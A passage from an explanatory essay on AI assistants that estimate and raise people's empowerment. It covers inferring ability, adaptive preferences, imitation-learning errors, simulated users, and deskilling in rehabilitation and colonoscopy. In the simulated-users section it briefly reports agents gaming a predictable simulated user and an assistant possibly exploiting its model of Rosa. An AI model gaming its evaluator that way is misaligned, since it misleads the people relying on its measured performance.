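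The same approach would help with Rosa. Suppose her neighbors hold a party on the terrace, and the assistant knows that she would enjoy it enough to have a 90% chance of going if she could climb. If she stays away, the probability that she can't use the stairs rises from 20% to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 71\%.$$

One missed party is slightly better evidence than 20 ordinary days, but only because the assistant knows what she wants. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues fixed either the rewards or the costs in each of their experiments, and leave open whether children can infer both together.

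A failed attempt is even better evidence of inability, because someone who tries to do something presumably wants to do it. In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated household robot to infer a person's current goal and six measures of capability: how high she can reach, how much she can lift, and how well she can open, close, switch on and switch off objects. The robot could see whether each attempted action succeeded, and its training data included the true goals and capabilities.

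Neither advantage would carry over fully to a real home. The simulated people followed an expert plan for their tasks, and their disabilities showed up as failed actions. Real people learn what they can't do and stop trying, so an assistant that arrives later may see no failures. Real people's true capabilities are also hard to determine. A more recent system, *PARAssist* (2026), uses a camera or recorded videos to rate people on 15 criteria from standard scales of physical and cognitive capacity. Such ratings could draw on how Rosa moves around her flat, so they wouldn't depend on whether she wants to visit the terrace.

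### Inferring mistaken beliefs and biases

A person may also be physically able to do something but fail because she misunderstands how it works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people act almost optimally given their own beliefs about what their actions do. Their program searches for the beliefs that best explain a person's actions.

Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander. The physics that best explained their unassisted play ran more slowly than the real game. For each key press, the program used this slower physics to estimate where the player seemed to expect the lander to go, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point. With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

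This method relies on knowing the players' goals during training. Reddy and colleagues found that without them, learning the right beliefs was usually too difficult. One known goal isn't enough, because a player who believed that every key led straight to the target could reasonably press any of them, so they used nine landing sites. They also assume that a person's beliefs stay the same, which suits someone who has practiced but still finds the controls unintuitive.

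The program can attribute errors only to mistaken beliefs, so a player who understood the game but reacted slowly might look like someone who thought the game was slow. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Reinterpreting players' commands might help in all of these cases, but explaining the physics would help only players who misunderstood it.

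Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner without specifying in advance which mistakes people make. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, moving around grid worlds that contained rewards. A neural network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational person, then learned a planner and the rewards together. Acting on the inferred rewards earned about 86% of the maximum on average. With the same kind of network, assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 80% and assuming perfect rationality earned 67%.

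Without the rational starting point, the figure fell to about 3% or slightly below zero, depending on the training method. The network could still predict behavior very well. For a simulated person with no bias, the version that started from scratch inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted 72% of moves when the walls changed, compared with 64% for the version that started out rational. Accurate predictions of everyday behavior are therefore not enough to show that an assistant understands what a person wants or can do.

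Near-rationality is one of the assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong say an observer must bring. As an alternative, Shah and colleagues tested learning the planner from tasks with known rewards, which earned 89.5%. Both approaches also assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks. The neural network was a poor substitute for an exact planner, and this approximation lost more than learning the biases gained. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so this loss should now be smaller, but a better network still needs an assumption to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make.

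An assistant can get better evidence by acting. In De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), the assistant suggests actions and learns about a person's goals and biases from whether she follows the suggestions. The most informative suggestions are those that different kinds of people would respond to differently. In simulations, an assistant that learned about biases helped more than one that ignored them. The method needs a model that already includes the possible biases, and a prior over them. Suggesting the terrace to Rosa could reveal that she had never thought of it. If she ignored the suggestion, the assistant still wouldn't know whether she couldn't go or didn't want to.

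### Incentives, tests and questions

Raising the reward for doing something separates reluctance from inability, provided the person cares about the reward. *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (2026) describes an experiment that measures ability first. The researchers set the weight of a heavy box at 35% of the maximum force each participant could produce. Participants then chose repeatedly between lifting a light box for a virtual £1 and the heavy one for £3 to £7. Someone who refuses at £3 but accepts at £7 was able to lift the box all along. (Fatigue complicates this, since a lift that is easy at the start may be harder later.)

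Mental abilities can go unused for similar reasons. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites experiments in which people could either remember something themselves or set a reminder. They set fewer reminders when doing so earned them fewer points. An assistant that judged people's memory by how many reminders they set might therefore underrate it.

Incentives don't always sharply distinguish inability from unwillingness. Suppose Rosa could climb the stairs but would be in pain for two days. No ordinary reward would persuade her, and for most purposes she is closer to someone who can't climb than to someone who doesn't feel like it. Goal-attainment power can represent this because a goal can be any set of states. Rosa can achieve "on the terrace" but not "on the terrace and not in pain".

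Testing people directly on the same task removes much of the uncertainty about motivation. Gopinath and colleagues did this when they named a breath and asked people to produce it. The result still depends on effort, and testing can do harm, since someone with weak legs could be injured if asked to try the stairs.

Asking people why they don't do something is often easier than inferring the reason from their behavior. In *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023), participants wanted a robot's help with tasks they found difficult, dangerous or laborious, but not with tasks that had personal meaning for them. One man didn't want a robot to feed his dog because he enjoyed talking to it at mealtimes. An assistant could hardly have learned this by observing how well he filled the bowl. But people may not answer frankly. Cao and colleagues point out that the fear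 of a label such as "disabled" can damage self-esteem, which gives people a reason to say they don't want to do something when in fact they can't.

### When people stop wanting what they can't have

She may also mean it, because people's preferences can change to fit what is available. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed these "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this process, which happens without the person noticing, from a deliberate effort to be content with what one has.

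Amartya Sen argued against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little. They can then seem content while lacking things that almost anyone would value. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them to question it. Such cases are one of the main arguments for Sen's capability approach, which Nussbaum also developed.

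The same argument counts against effective empowerment and for measures that ignore a person's current goals. Effective empowerment leaves out the terrace once Rosa stops trying to reach it. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant gradually learns a person's actual goals and gives them more weight. Rosa's loss of interest would then reduce the value of a stairlift, and the longer she went without one, the less reason the assistant would have to install it.

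Adaptive preferences also change what an assistant should conclude from her answer. Suppose again that 20% of people can't climb and that half of those who can have no interest in the terrace. Rosa says, truthfully, that she isn't interested. If inability has no effect on interest, her answer leaves the probability that she can't climb at 20%. But if 90% of people who can't climb have lost interest, it becomes

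$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 31\%.$$

Her lack of interest is then evidence that she can't climb the stairs, although an assistant might easily take it as a complete explanation for why she never goes up. The evidence is weak, because even on these numbers, 69% of the people who give that answer can climb the stairs and just don't care about the terrace.

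## Learned models of human behavior under new conditions

An assistant might predict Rosa's movements around her flat almost perfectly and still be wrong about her as soon as it moves the sofa. The usual way to learn a model of a person is behavioral cloning. It takes recorded pairs of situations and actions, $(s_i, a_i)$, and looks for the policy that makes those actions most likely:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

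A policy cloned from recorded human behavior can be accurate in situations like the recorded ones, but an assistant that raises empowerment is meant to put people in different situations. *Empower*, for example, learns from finished programs and then changes how programmers work by completing their lines.

### How one mistake leads to the next

Suppose the assistant is checking whether Rosa could still walk from her bed to the front door after it moved the sofa. It simulates the walk with a cloned model that predicts the wrong step 1% of the time in places she has been. After one wrong step, the simulated Rosa may be wedged behind a door, where the real Rosa has never stood. The model's training data doesn't show what she does there, so its next prediction is more likely to be wrong too.

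Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. To see why, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance of an error at step $t$ in a recorded situation, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average over all $T$ steps. Until the first error, the simulation has stayed in familiar situations, so the first error comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. At worst, that step and all the remaining ones are wrong, which makes $T - t + 1$ errors. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

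$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon.$$

If the model never recovers from a mistake, a 50-step walk with a 1% error rate contains about 11 wrong steps on average, and a 100-step walk contains about 37. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figures would be 0.5 and 1.

A learned policy's errors add much less cost if it can recover from them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learned policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If Rosa can step back from the door and carry on, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion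 to the length of the walk. If the wrong step is a fall, $u$ can be as large as the cost of failing at every remaining step.

### Recording people while the assistant is running

More records of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a video game by copying a human driver. Training on extra laps did not improve its steering, because the driver's laps were all much alike and none included getting back from the edge of the track. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the program that copied it got stuck when it was right up against one.

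Their remedy, DAgger, first trains a policy on the expert's own runs. It then runs that policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reaches, adds the answers to the old data, and trains again. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. A kart trained with an earlier method that also collected new data still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

An assistant can do much the same by recording what Rosa does in the situations it creates and refitting its model. This is easier than DAgger in one respect, because Rosa is the expert and her ordinary actions supply the right answers. But she has to live with the assistant's mistakes until it learns from them, whereas a kart can fall off a track many times without harm. The assistant also sees only how she pursues the goals she has, while goal-attainment power depends on how she would pursue many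 others.

Such data may be necessary even with modern learning methods. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't copy an expert everywhere, for instance because the learner and the expert perceive different things. These learners will inevitably make some mistakes and must interact with the environment to find out which ones have serious consequences. An assistant that can't tell when Rosa's hip hurts has the same problem.

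### How the search for empowerment finds the model's errors

Ordinary prediction errors can push an estimate either way. An assistant that searches for high estimates turns them into a consistent bias:

1. The assistant fits a model to records of Rosa in her flat as it is now.
2. It considers other ways to arrange the flat and estimates her empowerment in each.
3. It chooses the arrangement with the highest estimate. That arrangement may be good, or the model may be too optimistic about it, and the model's errors are largest for arrangements unlike the recorded one.
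4. Rosa lives with the new arrangement and has less control than the model predicted.
5. If the assistant refits its model, the estimate for this arrangement falls, and the assistant moves on to another whose estimate is still too high. If it doesn't refit, it leaves her where she is and credits her with control she lacks.

Suppose the present arrangement gives her 2.5 bits of empowerment, and the assistant knows this value exactly. Every alternative would give her 2 bits. The assistant's estimates for the alternatives are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits.

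| Alternatives considered | Average of the highest estimate among them | Chance that the assistant rearranges the flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 16% |
| 10 | 2.77 bits | 82% |
| 100 | 3.25 bits | Almost 100% |

Any rearrangement reduces Rosa's empowerment by half a bit, and the more thoroughly the assistant searches, the more likely it is to make one. Refitting the model helps slowly. Among 100 alternatives, about 16 have estimates above 2.5 bits. If trying one arrangement taught the assistant nothing about the rest, it would rearrange her flat about 16 times before putting everything back. Heitzig and Potham's diagram of their method includes a feedback path from the AI system's actions to its models. Their assistant also maximizes softly, choosing better-scoring actions more often rather than always, so it is less likely to seek out overestimated states.

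Whether the model overestimates or underestimates empowerment in unfamiliar situations depends partly on the measure. Suppose the assistant redesigns the lift's screen. The model has no data from the new screen, so it gives each of the eight buttons an equal probability, whatever floor Rosa wants. Effective empowerment computed from this model rises from 0.47 bits with the old screen to 3 bits with the new one. But Rosa would still go to floor 6 nine times in ten, so the true value would stay at 0.47 bits. The assistant has mistaken its own uncertainty about Rosa for her freedom, so it will prefer whichever screen it knows least about.

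The same uncertainty lowers goal-attainment power. With $\zeta = 2$, the new screen gets $\log_2(8 \times 0.125^2) = -3$ bits, even if Rosa could use every button reliably and really had 3 bits. An assistant using this measure would leave the old screen in place. Its estimates can still be too high if the model is confidently wrong, for instance if it predicts that she will be as accurate with the new screen's smaller buttons as she was on the old screen.

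### Predictions that make themselves true

So far, Rosa has behaved the same way in any given situation, and only the situations have changed. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes what it predicts. Suppose the assistant estimates Rosa's effective empowerment from her last 20 trips in the lift. If all 20 were to floor 6, the estimate is zero, so the assistant concludes that removing the buttons and taking her straight there would not reduce it. But if she wants floor 6 on 90% of trips, it takes 72 trips on average to get 20 in a row to that floor.

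From then on, every trip ends at floor 6 and every prediction is correct. The model is performatively stable, which means that retraining it on the data its own use produces gives the same model. A model that predicted floor 6 on 90% of trips, and led the assistant to keep the buttons, would also be stable. Both would be accurate, so testing their predictions couldn't show which one leaves Rosa better off. To find out, the assistant would have to offer the buttons again from time to time and see whether she uses them.

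A prediction can also become wrong because the assistant acts on it. If the assistant leaves Rosa to carry the shopping because the model predicts that she can manage, she may start ordering less of it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people's policy can account for some reactions of this kind, because the state includes the assistant's past actions and people can respond to them. In principle, a change in behavior can then be modeled as a response to a different state under the same policy. But if the state includes the whole history, no state ever occurs twice, so records cover very few of the possible states. People also gain and lose skill over time, which changes their policy even if they don't react to the assistant.

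### Whether small errors stay small

The most relevant theory concerns programs that infer what people want. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how wrong an inferred reward can be when the model of human behavior is slightly wrong. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$ and choose the values that make the recorded actions most likely under the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$. They measure how far this policy is from the person's real policy $\pi^*$ by the divergence $D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$.

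The first result is negative and applies when actions are continuous. For any set of records, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close as you like to the model in every situation, but whose reward the program estimates with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the records. These changes hardly affect the divergence because they cover such a tiny part of the range of actions, but the recorded actions are the only ones the program uses to estimate the reward.

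Real people are unlikely to have biases that fit a dataset so neatly. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly means that an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises doesn't become attractive again as it rises further. With a constant $c$ for how strongly the condition holds, the expected error is then at most proportional to the average divergence:

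$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The condition fails in some simple navigation problems. The bound can also be loose over long horizons. For a person who misjudges what their actions do, the limit on the divergence contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

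Hong and colleagues found modest errors in their experiments. They simulated people in grid worlds who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and in both cases a small divergence between the assumed model and the simulated behavior led to a small error in the inferred reward. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate all the recordings. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play toward the imitation policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

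This is encouraging for models that are nearly right, but a standard model may not be. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrational behavior itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks toward a small reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider the large one. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two rewards are worth about the same.

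### What carries over to empowerment

An estimate of goal-attainment power doesn't infer a reward, so unusual probabilities at a few recorded actions can't mislead it in the same way. The model's errors enter through predicted success instead. Let $\delta$ be the average probability per step that the model and the person act differently, when the two are matched as closely as possible, in the situations she would actually face. Over $T$ steps, they ever diverge with probability at most $T\delta$. If they don't diverge, they have the same outcome, so the estimated chance of success $\hat C$ satisfies

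$$|\hat C - C| \le T\delta.$$

With an error of 1% per step, the estimate for a ten-step task is off by at most ten percentage points.

This guarantee is hard to use because $\delta$ refers to situations under the new arrangement, while the records come from the old one. The human model must also be accurate for every goal in the sum, whereas the positive result for reward inference requires accuracy only for the reward the person actually has.

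Small errors can also add up across goals. Suppose Rosa can reach only one goal, with certainty, so her true power is 0 bits, but the model wrongly gives her a 1% chance of reaching each of 10,000 others. Her estimated power is $\log_2(1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.01^2) = 1$ bit with $\zeta = 2$, and 6 bits with $\zeta = 1.1$. A higher $\zeta$ therefore reduces the error from many slight overestimates.

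Hong and colleagues avoid bounding how well a program would perform if it acted on the inferred reward, because some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, and nobody knows in advance where the program will act. An assistant that maximizes empowerment itself chooses the environment. By searching for high empowerment estimates, it could find the conditions in which a small error matters most.

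### Simulated users compared with real ones

Language models can be used to predict how people will behave in situations that nobody has recorded. Developers now often test AI agents, and sometimes train them, with a language model playing the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between these simulated users and people were still scarce. Larger comparisons followed in 2026.

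*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The same AI agent served both groups, and it succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The agent looked better with most general-purpose language models than with people, partly because the models were more cooperative and gave more of the necessary details at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

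If every task had the same success rate, replacing 63.6% with 77.8% would overstate a customer's goal-attainment power by

$$2\log_2\frac{0.778}{0.636} = 0.58 \text{ bits}$$

with $\zeta = 2$. An error that was equal everywhere wouldn't change which arrangement an assistant prefers, but the errors are not equal everywhere. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks spread evenly from those where the agent always failed with a simulated user to those where it always succeeded. People in the United States succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks where the simulated user had never succeeded, and on only 39.0% of those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. The overall averages were much closer, at 45.2% for people and 50% for the simulated user.

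Some of that pattern comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five. Because of this selection effect, some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier on a second run with the same simulated user. The simulated user's accuracy also varied by group, with an average error of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

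The two studies found overall gaps of different sizes, and they used different agents and tasks. In both, people played assigned roles, so neither shows how customers behave when their own money is at stake.

Training a simulated user on real people's messages seems to work better than asking a language model to act like a user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small assistants that differed only in the simulated user used in training, then tested them with 283 people. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure was 58.1% when the simulated user was a model trained on messages real people sent to chatbots. That model received a summary of what the person wanted, so it was a goal-conditioned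 policy learned by behavioral cloning.

On a benchmark built from real conversations, training with a larger cloned model produced a better assistant, while larger role-playing models didn't help. The assistants trained with role-playing models also did much worse when paired with the cloned one, so their weaker results seem to come from learning one partner's habits. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a stronger form of this, which it calls user-simulator hacking. An agent trained with a very predictable simulated user appeared to learn phrasings that drew favorable replies, while the agent got worse at the tasks themselves. Varying the simulated user's replies more prevented the decline. An empowerment-maximizing assistant could exploit a cloned model of Rosa in the same way.

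Testing with several simulated users gives some protection. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests its trained agents with nine simulated users, but it notes that these simulated users may share biases and that nobody has yet tested the agents with people.

Simulated users can pass for real ones and still be poor predictors of what real users do. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four judges compared records of real and simulated programmers working with coding agents. The judges mistook the simulated programmer for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, which is close to guessing. But in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. Four existing sets of tests, including the one from *SWE-Together*, each detected at most six, and some overall scores were higher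 for simulated users told to accept broken work. The researchers' own tests caught all ten, although they designed those tests with the faults in mind.

One of the ten faults, mistaking a reaction to the old conditions for a lasting trait, matters especially for an assistant that changes a person's circumstances. For example, if a user was annoyed with the original agent, the simulated user can be critical of every agent. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests for this more directly by changing what the agent does and checking whether the simulated user adapts as the real one would. If a programmer objected only because the agent made an unwanted change, the simulated programmer shouldn't object to an agent that never makes it.

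Researchers could collect data that ordinary records lack by assigning people goals at random and counting how often they succeed. This comes close to measuring people's ability to attain goals, including ones they would never have chosen, though they may give up on an assigned goal sooner than on one of their own. An assistant's designers could run such tests under a few new conditions before trusting a model's estimates for the rest.

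## People who gain or lose skill over time

Even an accurate test of what someone can do goes out of date, because people improve at what they practice and often get worse at what they stop doing. An assistant influences both by deciding how much to leave to them. If a capability model treats skill as fixed, the resulting empowerment estimate includes the immediate benefit of help but omits the skill people may lose or fail to gain because they practice less.

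### Learning to park

Rosa has a new car and has to reverse it into a narrow space behind her building. After $n$ attempts of her own, her chance of getting it right is

$$p(n) = 0.9 - 0.4\,e^{-n/20}.$$

Her success rate starts at 50% and approaches 90% as she practices. The assistant can park the car for her and succeeds 80% of the time, but she learns nothing from watching it. She overtakes the assistant when $e^{-n/20} = 1/4$, which is after $20 \ln 4 \approx 28$ attempts of her own.

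By then she has failed more often than the assistant would have, and she needs time to catch up. Approximating the sum with an integral, her total successes over $N$ attempts are

$$0.9N - 8\big(1 - e^{-N/20}\big),$$

compared with $0.8N$ for the assistant. The totals are equal at about 78 attempts. At her furthest behind, she is only about three successes short.

An assistant that looks fewer than 78 attempts ahead will park the car itself, and will keep doing so forever, because Rosa hasn't practiced and each decision is identical to the first. An assistant that discounts future attempts instead of using a cutoff lets her practice only if its discount factor is above about 0.984 per attempt. An assistant that treats her skill as fixed at 50% never lets her practice, however far ahead it looks. Refitting its model wouldn't help, because she never makes the attempts that would show her improving.

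An interruption in the assistant's help could change the outcome. Once Rosa has made ten attempts, the break-even point for continuing drops from 78 further attempts to 43. An assistant with a horizon of 50 attempts would never let her start, but if it broke down while she made ten attempts and then measured her skill again, it would leave the parking to her.

The assistant can also give partial help. Suppose it lets Rosa steer and takes over only when she is about to hit something, and that this keeps the success rate at 80% until she can beat that alone but halves the speed at which she learns. She then passes 80% after about 55 attempts, without ever having done worse than the assistant would have. Practicing alone gives more total successes only after about 91 attempts, and its lead never exceeds two. Partial help is therefore a good compromise if people keep learning while they receive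 it.

### Robots that do too much of the work

Rehabilitation engineers have studied this question for decades, because robots that move a patient's weak arm or leg can discourage the patient from moving it. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, call this slacking and describe people with incomplete spinal cord injuries who used 60% less energy walking in a stiffly controlled robot than when therapists guided their legs by hand. Guidance can also interfere with learning directly, since it changes the task and leaves the learner less to work out.

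The usual answer is assist-as-needed control, in which the robot gives only as much help as the person needs to complete the movement. Many such controllers adjust the help after each movement by a rule of the form

$$P_{i+1} = f P_i + g\,e_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the amount of help on movement $i$, $e_i$ is the error, $g$ sets how strongly the robot reacts to errors, and $f$ is a forgetting factor. If $f = 1$, the help stays constant when the error is zero. If $f$ is below 1, the help shrinks until errors reappear.

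Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer note that the human motor system seems to follow a similar rule, lowering its effort when errors are small. Suppose a person and a robot lift an arm together, and let $e$ be the part of the weight that neither of them lifts. At each step, each keeps a fraction $f$ of its previous effort and adds $g\,e$, with $g = 0.3$ for both. Each effort then settles at $g\,e/(1-f)$. A robot with $f = 1$ can settle only when $e = 0$, and by then the person's effort has faded to zero. If the robot's $f$ is 0.8 and the person's is 0.9, the person lifts 55% of the weight and the robot 27%. The remaining 18% is error, which keeps the person working. So the robot's $f$ has to be lower than the person's, and the robot has to tolerate some error.

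Experiments with stroke patients fit this account. When a robot without a forgetting factor helped them reach, they let it do most of the work of lifting the arm. Adding the factor made them work harder, with only a small increase in error.

An assistant with a forgetting factor can still misjudge what a person can do. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) used a robot with a forgetting factor and asked stroke patients to follow a moving target with their weaker arm. The patients held up about half of the arm's weight. When they also had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen, they halved their effort and their vertical tracking error doubled. Beeps that sped up as the error grew brought both measures close to normal, and the patients spotted the symbols about as often as before. An assistant that estimated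 their strength during the distracting task would have underrated them.

Low error can also hide falling effort, because the robot makes up the difference. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, designed a controller that adjusts the robot's help and the weight given to the person's own force separately. They fed it and two ordinary assist-as-needed controllers the same artificial signal, in which the person's contribution dropped to 45%. The new controller put the person's share at 0.28, while the other two put it at 0.60 and 0.54. This makes slacking easier to detect, but they haven't tested whether it helps patients recover better.

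Some clinical evidence suggests that slacking reduces recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more improved less, though patients who slack may differ in other ways. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (2026), Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot that did nothing to prevent slacking, and the other used a robot that moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive.

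Physical help may still be useful on balance. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) combined nine trials with 272 stroke survivors and found a moderate benefit of 0.43 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.86. But this average is weak evidence about slacking. Slacking would do harm by reducing participation, and the review excluded trials in which one group had to participate more actively than the other. In one included trial, the review also counted assist-as-needed control as the treatment and constant guidance as the comparison, so the treatment group received less help than the comparison group.

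### Assistants that model a learner

An assistant that plans around practice needs to predict how a person's skill will change. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, make the person's beliefs about a robot part of the state that the robot plans over. Writing $\theta$ for those beliefs, $x$ for the physical state and $u$ for the person's actions, they model learning as

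$$\theta_{t+1} = f_L(\theta_0, x_{0:t+1}, u_{0:t}).$$

A neural network learns $f_L$ from recordings of people getting used to a robot, so the method doesn't need a particular psychological theory for it. The method does assume that each action is nearly optimal given what the person believes at the time.

Simulations compared a robot that modeled how people learn with one that didn't. The simulated person was steering toward a tray that was too full. The robot that modeled learning pushed hard at first, changed the person's mind and then needed to help less. The other robot pushed too weakly to change anything, and eventually just carried out the person's commands.

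Ten people then steered a real robot arm that drifted to one side. When the robot taught them, it began by exaggerating the drift, and their commands were closer to ideal than when they learned alone (p = 0.001). An assistant that maximized a person's control at each moment would never do this, because exaggerating the drift makes the arm harder to steer at first. The experiment measured commands during lessons of a few minutes, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

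Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022), in *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, warn that people can come to depend on assistance, and that most shared-control systems assume the person's policy is fixed. They considered planning lessons with a model of learning, but judged that no adequate model existed for motor tasks. Their program instead divides expert performances into short skills, looks for the skills missing from a student's attempts, and builds drills from those skills. They tested it on people learning to park a simulated car with an awkward joystick and to write in the Balinese alphabet. Practicing separate skills improved performance by about 40% compared with practicing whole tasks, and individualized drills improved it by up to a further 25%.

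More recent work does plan with a model of motor learning. In *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026), Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues had people move a cursor by bending their fingers in a glove that measured 20 joint angles. Many different hand movements move the cursor the same way, so someone can hit a target without learning much about the controls. The program therefore estimates what the person has learned about how their joints move the cursor, and chooses the next target by simulating several attempts ahead. In a study with 36 people, choosing targets this way sped up learning by about 23% compared with random targets and about 17% compared with always giving people the movement they did worst.

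A model of skill can also leave out the person's patience. The planner sometimes switched back and forth between the same two targets, which people in pilot tests found monotonous and tiring, so Kamboj and colleagues added some randomness to its choices.

### What happens to doctors who use AI

These experiments last hours or weeks, and their participants are still learning. Evidence about professionals comes from colonoscopy, where software can now highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

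Budzyń and colleagues studied four centers in Poland that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations done without it, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomized, so differences in patients or season might explain some of the drop. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

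A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
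|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved significantly while the software was on. Their later rate looks higher than their first, but the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for patients and other factors (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so a moderate gain or loss remains possible.

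The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI while their centers were using it routinely, and they may have come to expect its prompts. The Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether, which gave them time to readjust. The studies also used different measures of detection.

People can lose out on skill they would have gained, even if the skill they already have doesn't decline. If the assistant always parks for Rosa, her own success rate stays at 50%, when practice would have raised it to 90%. Comparing her skill before and after would show no harm. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and they might have improved faster or slower in that time without AI. Finding out would require a comparison with similar doctors who never used it, and the trial had no such group.

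### Whether losing a skill means losing power

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that if AI erodes some skills, people don't necessarily become less empowered. They looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition concerns what happens in a situation, not what people are capable of, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS has lost a skill without becoming disempowered.

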